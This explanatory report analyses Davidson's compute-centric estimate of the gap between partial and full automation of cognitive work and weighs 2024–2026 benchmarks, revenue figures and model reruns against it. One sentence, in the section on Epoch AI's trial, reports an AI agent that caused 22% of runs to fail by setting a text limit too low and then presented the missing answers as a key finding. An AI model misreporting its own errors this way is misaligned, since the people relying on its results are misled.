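# How AI progress from 2024 to 2026 bears on the compute gap between partial and full automation

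## The compute gap between partial and full automation, as first estimated

Forecasters use the effective FLOP gap to describe how much harder full automation is than partial automation. It is the computing power needed to train AI that can do all human cognitive work, divided by the computing power needed to train AI that can do a fifth of it. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimated the gap at about 10,000.

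Tom Davidson wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. His underlying question was how many years would pass between AI becoming good enough to matter a great deal to the economy and AI becoming able to replace human thinking altogether. Forecasters call this takeoff speed. A short takeoff leaves governments little time to react to early warnings and safety researchers little time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

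An earlier report, Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors", had estimated how much computation it would take to train human-level AI, partly by comparison with brains and evolution, and when training runs would grow that large. Davidson added a second, lower threshold for AI that can do only part of the work. The gap is the distance between the two thresholds. The idea is still in use. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research group Epoch AI, has a parameter for the gap, and the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Davidson's model as a formal framework for takeoff.

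### What the gap measures

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOP it uses. Researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same performance with fewer operations, so comparing raw FLOP counts across years is misleading. Davidson therefore uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to those of 2020. If algorithms become ten times as efficient as they were in 2020, a run of 1e25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) counts as 1e26 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

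The numbers are so large that it is easier to count factors of ten, or orders of magnitude (OOMs). If C₂₀ and C₁₀₀ are the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks, then

gap = log₁₀(C₁₀₀ / C₂₀)

and a ratio of 10,000 is a gap of 4 OOMs.

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that the human brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. This includes nearly all office work and a good deal of manual work. A plumber looking at a leak and deciding what to try next is doing a cognitive task, but turning the wrench doesn't count. The percentages weight each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, so if people earned 3% of all wages while writing software, writing software would be 3% of the total. Fixing the weights at 2020 matters because a task's share of the economy tends to shrink once machines do it cheaply,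 so updating the weights would understate automation.

AI can "readily" perform a task if adapting the workflow to the AI would be profitable and organisations could finish the adaptation within a year by making it a priority. Suppose an AI can write a good presentation, but only from a plan in a format that nobody in the office produces. The task counts if changing this would take a few months and pay for itself, even if no company has done so yet, but not if it would take years of reorganisation. Actual use may therefore lag well behind what AI could do with modest effort, which is what the definition covers.

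Davidson also distinguishes between AI being able to perform a task and being able to automate it. AI can readily automate a task only if there are enough chips to run the copies needed to replace the people now doing it. He defines the compute gap by which tasks AI can perform, but reports takeoff times by which tasks it can automate. The distinction makes little difference in most of his scenarios, because a world with enough chips to train an AI that can perform these tasks usually has enough to run a great many copies of it.

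Davidson measures the gap from 20% automation, a starting point he calls fairly arbitrary. A threshold of 5% would be too low, because one or two isolated successes such as self-driving vehicles could meet it. A threshold of 50% would be too late, because AI might already be transforming the world by then. The value of automating 20% of cognitive work is also easy to picture in money. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to labour, so AI that could do 20% of the work could add roughly $10 trillion a year.

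### The evidence in 2023

Nobody had trained either of the two systems that define the gap, so Davidson inferred its size from indirect evidence. In the full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, he weighted each consideration from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Gap it pointed to | Weight (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation, together with the limits of existing AI | Under about 9 OOMs | 5 and 3 |
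| How AI, chiefly language models, improves with training compute | About 5 OOMs | 4 across domains, 3 within one |
| How ability varies with brain size and IQ | About 2 OOMs | 3 for humans, 2 for animals |
| Practical difficulty of partly automating jobs | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |
| Horizon length | Over 5 OOMs | 2 |
| **Overall** | **About 4 OOMs (range 1 to 8)** | |

Davidson's median guess was that full automation would take 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run he knew of, for Google's language model PaLM, had used about 3e24. He judged that even a run 300 times larger, about 1e27, would not produce AI that could readily do a fifth of cognitive work. If partial automation takes more than 1e27 FLOP and full automation takes 1e36, the gap between them has an upper bound of 9 OOMs.

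For language models, Davidson looked at how much better OpenAI's GPT-3 was than GPT-2, which had used about 300 times less training compute, and guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to go from partial to full automation. He also used extrapolations of benchmark scores, in which models mastered the easiest tests with about 4 OOMs less training compute than the hardest. Because jobs vary more than language benchmarks do, he took the true gap to be wider. Evidence from human brains suggested a smaller gap. People with somewhat larger brains score somewhat higher on IQ tests, and extrapolating that relationship very far ("heroically", in Davidson's word) suggests that a hundredfold increase in training compute is enough to get from a person who could do little paid work to one who could do nearly all of it.

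Horizon length, a concept from Bio Anchors, is how long a model must work before it gets a useful signal about whether it is doing well. It differs from the time horizons in recent AI evaluations, which measure how long a task takes a skilled person. If an AI for a fifth of tasks needed only ten seconds of work per signal in training, while an AI for the remaining tasks needed a month, training the second would take about five orders of magnitude more compute. Davidson gave this little weight, because he was unsure that the concept was useful or that the two systems' horizon lengths would differ so much.

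The argument about jobs is less obvious, but it is the main practical reason to expect a narrow gap. One person holds all the context for a job and moves between dozens of small tasks, so handing some of them to a machine means reorganising the rest. Davidson illustrates the effect with a toy case. Suppose there are 100 basic tasks, each job consists of 90 of them, and partial automation is too awkward to bother with until AI can do 80 of a job's 90 tasks. As AI masters the basic tasks one at a time, almost nothing happens in the economy for a long while, and then nearly every job becomes partly automatable shortly before it becomes fully automatable. The one-year condition in "readily" strengthens the argument because it rules out the decades of reorganisation that firms have usually needed to absorb a new technology. All this narrows the gap by making the 20% mark harder to reach, not by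 making full automation easier.

One reason to expect a wider gap is that machines are very good at some things and poor at others. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson points out that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, by methods that came nowhere near automating all of them. AI might do the same to the tasks of 2020. It has an advantage where data are plentiful, where checking an answer is easier than finding one, and where mistakes do little harm. If those conditions hold for a fifth of paid work and fail for much of the rest, the gap could be very wide. The comparisons with brains don't account for this unevenness, because they treat intelligence as a single scale.

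### How firm was the best guess?

Davidson settled on 4 OOMs and thought anything from 1 to 8 was plausible. He thought a gap below about 2 OOMs was hard to reconcile with how AI abilities had grown with compute, and with the likelihood that AI would have large advantages at particular tasks. He thought a gap much above 5 OOMs fit poorly with the evidence from brains. His estimate is a judgement, in part a weighted average of the rows in the table. It also varied slightly, and he gave his median as 3 to 4 OOMs on the slides for his talk *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*

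In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft objects to averaging the estimates because several of them are really lower bounds. The reviewer also calls the gap probably the most important input to Davidson's model. The objection is fair. If evidence from brains shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs, and evidence from benchmarks shows that it is at least 4, then it is at least 4, and the average of 3 has no particular meaning. The reviewer would have put much more weight on how AI performance differs between domains, and much less on how it improves within one. For example, the compute needed to get from amateur to champion at Go is weak evidence of how much more compute the hardest paid work needs than the easiest.

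The reviewer also noted that some sources of difficulty might add up. Reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error, had needed about 4 OOMs more training compute than language models of similar size. If the hardest valuable tasks required reinforcement learning, the spread between them and the easiest language task could exceed 8 OOMs.

The evidence from AI systems alone supports a figure above 4. The main reason the estimate isn't higher is the complexity of real jobs, but that argument is unquantified. The range of 1 to 8 is better supported than the central estimate of 4.

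Davidson's simulations used a slightly smaller figure. He ran his model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values (a Monte Carlo analysis). Some draws combined a low compute requirement for full automation with a very wide gap. This put the 20% mark so low that AI would already have been doing a noticeable share of the world's work in 2023, which it was not. Davidson therefore redrew the inputs whenever they implied that existing AI could readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development. This removed many of the wide gaps and lowered the median from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

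### Width, end point and speed

Three quantities in this framework are easy to run together:

- The **width** is the gap itself, about 4 OOMs.
- The **end point** is the effective compute at which AI can readily perform all cognitive tasks. Davidson's median was 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He took the Bio Anchors median of 1e35 for AI that transforms the economy and added one OOM, because doing every cognitive task is a higher bar.
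- The **speed** is how many OOMs of effective compute the largest training run gains each year.

With the end point at 1e36 and a width of 4, the 20% mark falls at 1e32. Now suppose someone shows that both marks are lower than Davidson thought, at 1e34 and 1e30. Full automation is then much nearer, but the width is still 4. If instead the end point drops to 1e34 and the 20% mark stays at 1e32, the width halves. A headline such as "AGI will take less compute than expected" fits both cases. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is Davidson's term for AI that can readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks.)

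The end point affects both the width of the gap and the speed of crossing it. A low end point leaves less room for a gap, since the 20% mark has to lie above existing AI. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's best guess for the width falls to 2–3 OOMs if the end point is 1e30 and rises to 5–6 if it is 1e38 or more. A low end point also tends to raise the speed, because training runs would still be using a small share of the world's chips when the crossing began, and a company could enlarge them quickly by buying a bigger share. When Davidson reran the simulations with a median end point of about 1e31, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

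If the compute needed for full automation is held fixed, a wider gap counterintuitively makes full automation arrive sooner. Widening the gap lowers the 20% mark, so useful AI appears earlier and starts speeding up research earlier. Takeoff lasts longer, but it starts early enough that it still ends sooner. Experimenting with the model, Davidson found that narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three years. Evidence for a narrow gap therefore doesn't, by itself, suggest that full automation is close.

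### From eight years to three

The basic calculation divides the compute gap by the growth rate of effective compute to get the time needed to cross it. Effective compute in the largest training run is the money spent on chips, multiplied by the computation each dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs.

Davidson first estimated the speed of the crossing by assuming that AI gave no help with research. He also assumed that, once companies and governments grasped how much was at stake, they would devote a growing share of the world's chips to a single training run. In his example, this supplies 1 OOM fairly quickly, until the share reaches a practical ceiling. More chips, better chips and better algorithms supply the other 3 OOMs, at a combined rate of about 0.4 a year. These improvements continue while the share is rising, so the crossing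 takes 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 years, or about eight. The average speed is about 0.5 OOMs a year.

If the gap were only 2 OOMs, the larger share of chips would cover half of it. Crossing the gap would then take two to three years, much less than half the time needed for a gap twice as wide.

AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work would presumably do some AI research too, and the second half of Davidson's analysis adds this feedback. If AI takes over a fraction x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). If AI also does its tasks in far greater volume than people did, the multiplier could reach about 1/(1 − x)³, on Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks. Automating 20% of tasks would therefore multiply output by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64. Each gain in effective compute lets AI do more of the research,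 so progress accelerates all the way across the gap.

A more careful treatment of human investment, including delays that the toy example left out, raises the estimated time to cross the gap from eight years to about 12. Adding AI's contribution to research and to economic growth cuts it to about five. Using the simulations' smaller median gap of 3.3 OOMs brings it to about four. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the economy at large gives a median of about three years. The crossing took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

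Only one of those steps changes the width of the gap. The largest reduction, from 12 years to five, comes entirely from crossing the gap faster, with the width still at 4 OOMs. The slides reach about the same three-year answer more simply, by dividing 3.5 OOMs by 1.3 OOMs a year. That speed is only a little above the 1 OOM a year that Davidson estimated the field had averaged over the previous decade, so the three-year figure doesn't depend on an extraordinary acceleration, though it does depend on AI progress being smooth. Davidson's model leaves out sudden jumps in ability, shortages of data and delays in putting AI to work. When he adjusted for these using his own judgment, his median stayed at three years but the range widened, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

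The main results leave out the possibility of substituting computation spent running a model for computation spent training it, which has turned out to matter more than it seemed to in 2023. A trained model often does better if it can think for longer or try many answers. Davidson thought this might lower the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, possibly more, and bring his best-guess date forward by about five years. The reviewer wanted the substitution switched on by default. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer also argued that getting a model to reason in steps was a change in kind that no measure of algorithmic efficiency would capture, and that some trick of that sort might push AI "rapidly over the finish line" within a few years.

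Since 2024 AI companies have built their leading systems around models that reason at length. Those systems now complete far longer tasks and write much of the companies' own code, but these advances don't necessarily mean the gap is smaller. A model that finishes longer tasks may be further along a gap of the same width, and one that writes code may be raising the speed at which the gap is crossed. Extra thinking time might lower the end point and the 20% mark together, or lower one more than the other. Interpreting each new fact therefore requires working out which of the three quantities it changes.

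## How much cognitive work AI can already do

Davidson's gap begins where AI can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. If AI has passed that point, only part of the gap remains; otherwise, all of it does. The width of the gap can't be inferred from this.

Published figures for how much work machines can do range from 0.3% to about 80%, and both come from the same study. The figures differ mostly because they measure different things, which is easiest to see in a single job.

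### One job counted four ways

An accountant might work 160 hours a month (the hours here are invented for illustration). Recording transactions and matching them to bank statements takes 60 hours, preparing reports takes 30, and deciding how to treat unusual items takes another 30. Chasing people for missing invoices and meeting with clients take 20 hours each.

AI could help with everything except the meetings, so 140 hours are "exposed" to it. Given tidy files and a clear brief, it might match the accountant's work on the records and the reports, which together take 90 hours. In the real office, though, the records sit in three systems and some invoices arrive as photographs. Suppose that within a year the firm could solve these problems for 40 of the 60 record-keeping hours, but someone would then have to spend 10 hours checking the results. AI would save 30 hours on the records. It would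 save no time on the reports, because they depend so heavily on what only the accountant knows that correcting a draft takes as long as writing one. So far the firm has used AI only to match card payments, which used to take eight hours.

| Measure | What it counts | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | AI could do or speed up part of the task | 140 | 88% |
| Passed in a test | AI matches an expert on a prepared version of the task | 90 | 56% |
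| Readily performed | The firm could profitably give the task to AI within a year | 30 | 19% |
| Handed over | The firm already has | 8 | 5% |

Davidson's 20% mark refers to the share of work AI could readily perform, which nobody measures directly. Exposure estimates and test results usually overstate that share, while current use usually understates it.

Measures of exposure give the highest estimates. *What work can robots do?* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimates that about 80% of US job tasks, weighted by working time, are exposed to language models or robots. Robots can perform tasks that take up 34% of working hours, so at least 46% must be exposed to language models. If exposure were the right measure, AI would already be well past the 20% mark.

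Exposure isn't the right measure, as the figures for robots show. Robots can do most of the tasks in their 34% only in limited settings, and they are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, Anthropic expects that share to take 40 years to reach 10%. Software is far cheaper to copy than a robot, so the gap between exposed work and work that is profitable to automate should be smaller for language models. But exposure figures leave out the cost of fitting AI into a workplace and checking its output, and Davidson's definition of "readily" depends on those costs.

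### What AI revenue implies

Davidson used the size of the AI market to check how far AI had come. If automating 20% of cognitive work is worth about $10 trillion a year, automating 1% is worth about $0.5 trillion. In 2023, estimates of the market's size ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so Davidson concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

In 2026 the largest AI developers each take in tens of billions of dollars a year. By this measure, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue accounts for 0.1% of cognitive work. The leading developers' combined revenue is still below the 1% mark and far below the 20% mark.

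This comparison is much weaker than it looks. The yardstick is the value of all the work AI could readily do, while revenue is what customers pay for the AI they actually use. Suppose AI could already do 20% of cognitive work, worth $10 trillion a year. If firms had handed over a tenth of that work, and paid AI companies a tenth of what the labour used to cost, the AI companies would earn

$10 trillion × 0.1 × 0.1 = $100 billion.

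If AI could instead do only 1% of the work, and firms had handed over all of that 1% at a fifth of the old labour cost, revenue would again be $100 billion. Telling these cases apart requires evidence on adoption and prices as well as revenue.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, customers could buy ten times as much AI as the year before and still spend about a quarter less. The price of the best model falls more slowly. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens (fragments of words) for Claude Fable 5.2, down from $50 for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Revenue therefore depends a good deal on whether customers move up to the newest model or keep using last year's at a lower price.

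Adoption is also slow. According to *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has found that AI use in workplaces falls short of the industry's claims. Low prices and slow adoption both make revenue an underestimate of what AI can do.

Revenue can also overestimate how much work AI does. People pay for chatbots to plan holidays and settle arguments, which replaces no paid work. Companies pay for pilot projects that they later abandon, or for drafts that an employee has to redo. Adding up sales across the industry also counts some money twice, because a software firm that builds on someone else's model pays part of its revenue to the model's developer. These errors are probably smaller than the underestimate, but because of them, even $10 trillion in revenue wouldn't strictly prove that AI had reached the 20%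 mark.

### Tests on paid work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI, tests AI more directly by giving it whole freelance projects that somebody was paid to do and checking whether the results are good enough.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633. Human graders compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work passes.

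When the benchmark came out, the best AI agent passed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. In November, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, roughly double the scores of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects both better models and better ways of using them. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. For the mid-2026 round, the testers raised it to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. They also gave the agents more than 30 professional applications and added a second AI to criticise each draft until it approved the work or the money ran out. This setup is a fairer test of what AI can do than the original.

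One project shows how much a pass requires. The client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture, but the 3D model it delivered was malformed and didn't match the picture. An AI grader that never opens the 3D file would miss these flaws. When the Center for AI Safety tried automated grading, the AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human graders passed 6.25%.

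A score of 41.3% on the RLI doesn't mean that AI can readily do 41% of cognitive work, most obviously because the sample isn't representative. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and lean towards design, architecture, video and audio. Scale Labs excluded work whose success takes a long time to judge and work that required talking to the client, which rules out customer service and tutoring. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, also warns against treating the score as a share of the world's jobs.

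A pass on the RLI is not enough to meet Davidson's definition, which requires the handover to be profitable. At $150 per attempt and a success rate of 15.8%, Fable 5 could cost as much as $950 per accepted project, which is more than the average project's price, though the true figure is lower because $150 is a ceiling. A success rate of 41.3% would bring the maximum down to about $360, below the average human price but still above the median. These figures exclude the cost of paying someone to work out which projects succeeded.

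GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers more ordinary office work and gives a much higher number. Its tasks come from the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, and from the five highest-earning occupations in each that are mainly digital. Epoch AI counts 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. The AI and a human expert each produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation, and another expert ranks the two without knowing which is which. In OpenAI's updated results, the best model won or tied on roughly 74% of tasks.

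More recent models have been compared mainly with each other. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866, just ahead of Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Elo ratings, also used in chess, rank the models but don't measure how often each one matches a human expert. The 74% figure is therefore still more useful here, though it is out of date.

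The gap between GDPval and the RLI comes partly from the kind of work, since language models are better at spreadsheets and reports than at 3D models and animation. It also comes from how much of a job each test covers. A GDPval task requires a single deliverable and comes with the necessary material, while an RLI project may require a dozen files that have to agree with one another, which creates many more ways to fail.

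Neither mix of tasks matches Davidson's weighting by wages, but GDPval's is closer. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue against choosing fields by their share of the economy because the impact of AI is so uneven. They prefer to test the fields where the strongest models matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. That makes sense for comparing the latest models, but it would bias an estimate of the share of all cognitive work AI can do, so GDPval's approach is better for that purpose. They also observe that many tasks aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, which bears on Davidson's profitability condition.

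### From a passed test to a finished job

Both tests also leave out the work of finding out what the task is, which takes up much of an ordinary working day. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the RLI, GDPval and a third benchmark in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They concluded that even high scores wouldn't imply the automation of whole digital professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. They do expect AI to become more useful as its scores rise.

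Tests that make AI find its own context support them. AA-Briefcase simulates projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of source files that include emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 led when The Decoder published *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, but it met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. Fable 5.2 now satisfies 66.1% of the individual requirements on a revised version. A client who needs a finished job cares about the share of tasks that meet every requirement, which can be much lower than the share of requirements met. If a task has ten requirements and AI meets each one independently 90% of the time, it meets all ten only about 35% of the time.

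Epoch AI ran into the same problem when it tried to automate its own staff. In a trial described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count that as failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

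The following month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models on Epoch's tasks and found that none met the standard.

That result seems inconsistent with a score of 41.3% on the RLI, but it partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always make AI look incapable. A fair score for Epoch's work is therefore a little above zero, though 11 tasks from one research organisation are weak evidence about the economy.

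The charting task is also a rare documented case of work moving from a test to actual use. For the workforce as a whole, the best evidence on use comes from surveys. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey of how American workers are adopting generative AI in their jobs. The survey includes people who never use AI, so it is more useful here than an AI company's own records, such as Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by type of work. If a third of those conversations concerned software, we would know that programmers use Claude a lot, but not what fraction of programming Claude does, because the records don't cover the hours people spend working without it.

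Even a perfect survey of AI use could overstate how much work is automated and understate how much AI could readily do. An accountant who asks a chatbot to explain a tax rule and then does the return by hand would count as using AI for the task, despite not having handed it over. A firm that hasn't tried AI may have plenty of work it could hand over next year, which the survey would miss.

### A range for the current share

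Since no test samples cognitive work in proportion to wages, any estimate of the current share has to combine measurement with guesswork. One rough method is to multiply three fractions:

- the share of cognitive work that consists of self-contained assignments, or that firms could reorganise into them within a year
- the share of those assignments that AI completes to an acceptable standard
- the share of those successes that still pay once the firm has covered the checking and the failed attempts.

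The 41% success rate for AI comes from the RLI, but the other two fractions are guesses. A pessimist might guess that a quarter of cognitive work can take this form and that 30% of the successes are worth having, which gives 0.25 × 0.41 × 0.3, or about 3%. An optimist might guess 60% and 80%, which gives about 20%.

A range of 3% to 20% is defensible on the evidence from late 2026. AI has probably not reached Davidson's starting mark, but it could be close. Using GDPval's 74% in place of the RLI's 41% would raise the optimistic figure to about 36%, and one argument for doing so is that office documents make up a bigger part of the world's paid work than 3D models do. But GDPval's experts compared finished documents and did not face the consequences of mistakes in them, and the results from AA-Briefcase and Epoch show how far AI falls short when it has to assemble the context itself.

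The range is moving quickly. Only a few months earlier, the same guesses would have given 1% to 8%, based on Fable 5's score of 15.8%. The progress also seems broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's output on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found that AI mostly improves across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. If AI's output on many tasks is approaching an acceptable standard at the same time, a modest improvement in quality could make it acceptable on a large number of them.

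Better tests could narrow the range considerably. The guess about profitable successes widens the range most and is also the easiest to replace with data. The people who run the RLI could record what each attempt cost and how long a client needs to tell a good deliverable from a bad one. Estimating how much work firms could turn into self-contained assignments is harder. It would require a random sample of paid tasks, weighted by wages and including those that depend on colleagues and clients, and firms willing to spend a year trying to hand those tasks over to AI.

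## Compute models rerun with newer data

Two models from 2025 apply Davidson's framework to newer data. An update of his own simulation moves full automation from 2040 to about 2028 by changing the speed and the end point. Epoch AI's *GATE* has its own version of the gap. In both models, the modeller assumes the width of the gap.

### Faster growth and a lower end point

Davidson's simulation had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. By early 2025, when the update appeared, Epoch AI was finding much faster growth. Each year the largest training runs used 4 to 5 times as much physical compute as the year before, and algorithms became about 3 times as efficient. Together, these gains increased effective compute roughly 12-fold a year.

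The update's author calls this five times faster, which is true of the yearly multiples. But in OOMs the speed rises from 0.40 to 1.08 a year, which is 2.7 times faster. With the width at 4 OOMs and no help from AI, the crossing time falls from

4 ÷ 0.40 = 10 years

to

4 ÷ 1.08 = 3.7 years.

The other change concerns where existing systems stand. The author estimated that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, represented about 1e27 FLOP of effective compute and could readily perform about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's simulation puts roughly 2 OOMs between 1% and 20% automation, and 4 more between 20% and 100%. A system at 2.5% has already covered part of the first stretch, so about 5.3 OOMs remain:

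1e27 × 10^5.3 ≈ 2e32 FLOP.

Davidson's figure was 1e36, so the end point drops by 3.7 orders of magnitude. Because the gap is still 4 orders of magnitude wide, the 20% mark drops by the same amount, from 1e32 to 2e28.

Some of this drop may come from a change of units. Davidson's report gives the 1e36 in terms of 2020 algorithms, but *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results from his simulation, gives the same number in terms of 2022 algorithms. The update also uses 2022 algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the two baselines differ by a factor of nine, or about 1 OOM.

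Rerunning the simulation with each change gives these dates:

| What changes | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2040 |
| Growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| End point | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

A rough hand calculation comes close to the last date. From 1e27 in late 2024, the 20% mark is 1.3 orders of magnitude away, which takes 1.2 years and leads to early 2026. Another 3.7 years leads to late 2029. The simulated date is a year earlier because AI speeds up research along the way.

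In the updated simulation, the crossing from partial to full automation begins in 2026 and lasts two to three years. In the original, it began in 2036 and lasted about four. Most of the change in the forecast therefore comes from the earlier start.

The original 2040 date came from a single run with Davidson's best guesses. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports that drawing the inputs at random gave a median of 2045, and that full automation didn't arrive before 2100 in 11% of those runs. The update has three scenarios but no comparable set of random draws, so its late 2028 date is better read as the result of one set of inputs than as a median forecast.

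### Where the new end point comes from

The 2.5% figure is a judgement based mainly on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. The leading models of late 2024 did about as well on these problems as human researchers working for four hours, at about a tenth of the cost. People did better than the models when both had more time. The author considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible and admitted that the figure is hard to base on evidence.

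One way to estimate the share of AI researchers' work that has been automated is by how much they would pay for AI tools. Davidson weights tasks by wages, so 1% of the work of someone who earns $500,000 a year is worth $5,000, or about $400 a month. The author thought AI researchers would probably pay more than that. They might well have, but people also pay for tools that help with tasks they still do themselves, so this method probably overstates the share automated.

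The guess doesn't matter very much. If the systems of 2024 could do only 1% of AI research, the end point would be 1e33, and if they could do 10%, it would be about 3e31. The difference is 1.5 orders of magnitude, or less than a year and a half at the new speed.

The assumed width of the gap matters more. Each OOM added to it raises the end point by an OOM, because the calculation starts from existing systems and adds the gap on top. The lower end point of 2e32 FLOP for AGI can't show whether the gap has narrowed, because it was calculated by assuming that the gap had stayed the same.

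The spacing below the 20% mark is another weak point. Davidson chose the shape of the simulation's curve partly for convenience, and he expected the distance from 1% to 20% to be at least about as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. That would make it about 4 OOMs, compared with 2 in the simulation. With that spacing, a system at 2.5% would have about 6.8 OOMs to go, and the end point would be 6e33. If automation instead rose by the same number of percentage points with every OOM, as it does in *GATE*, only 4.9 OOMs would remain and the end point would be about 7.5e31. The two end points are almost 2 OOMs apart, even though both curves have the same width above 20% and start from the same observation.

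The 2.5% also refers to AI research, while Davidson's gap covers all cognitive work. AI research is probably easier to automate than most work, since it happens on computers and its results are often quick to check, so the same systems would have been at a lower percentage for the whole economy. The author argues that the rest would soon follow because, in the simulation, fully automating AI research raises effective compute by 6 to 7 OOMs within a year. But nobody has observed the acceleration this relies on. Without it, the end point for the whole economy would be higher than 2e32, and the difference would take years to make up.

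### How the scenarios have fared

The update's three scenarios differ in several inputs, including the width of the compute gap. About two-thirds of the gap from 1% to 100% automation lies above 20%. The converted widths in the fourth column are based on this fraction.

| Scenario | Share of AI research in 2024 | Width from 1% (OOMs) | Width from 20% (OOMs) | Growth | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
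| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 | 3 | No slowdown | 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 | 4 | Modest slowdown | 2027–28 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 | 5.3 | Sharp slowdown | About 2035 |

The author didn't base the narrower and wider gaps on new evidence. The aggressive scenario uses a narrower gap to get a low end point without assuming that the systems of 2024 could already do a lot of research. The conservative scenario's wider gap represents a longer tail of difficult tasks.

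The aggressive scenario has failed, since AI at the end of 2026 is not close to performing every cognitive task. This is only weak evidence against a 3-OOM gap, because the scenario also assumed a high starting share and no slowdown in growth, and either assumption could be wrong instead.

In the central scenario, AI agents would be starting to work by the end of 2025 but would still fail in obvious ways, Anthropic would probably have reached its AI Safety Level 3, and OpenAI would have released o4 but not o5. These predictions were mostly right. Anthropic activated its Level 3 protections in May 2025, and agents failed nearly all of the Remote Labor Index's projects when it came out later that year. OpenAI released o4-mini but no full-size o4. The prediction that matters most here, that AI would be able to automate about 10% of AI research, can't be scored because nobody measured it.

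For the end of 2026 the record is more mixed:

- **Drafts that people trust as a starting point.** This roughly came true for office documents like GDPval's, though the work in Epoch AI's own trial fell short.
- **Society waking up to AGI.** In Davidson's model this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of the economy's tasks and 20% of AI research. The first figure is inside the 3% to 20% range that the evidence on paid work supports.
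- **About 30% of cognitive work automatable.** This looks too high, as even the optimistic end of that range is 20%.
- **Mass layoffs in some industries.** The author expected these but was unsure of their size. Slow adoption in workplaces counts against them so far.

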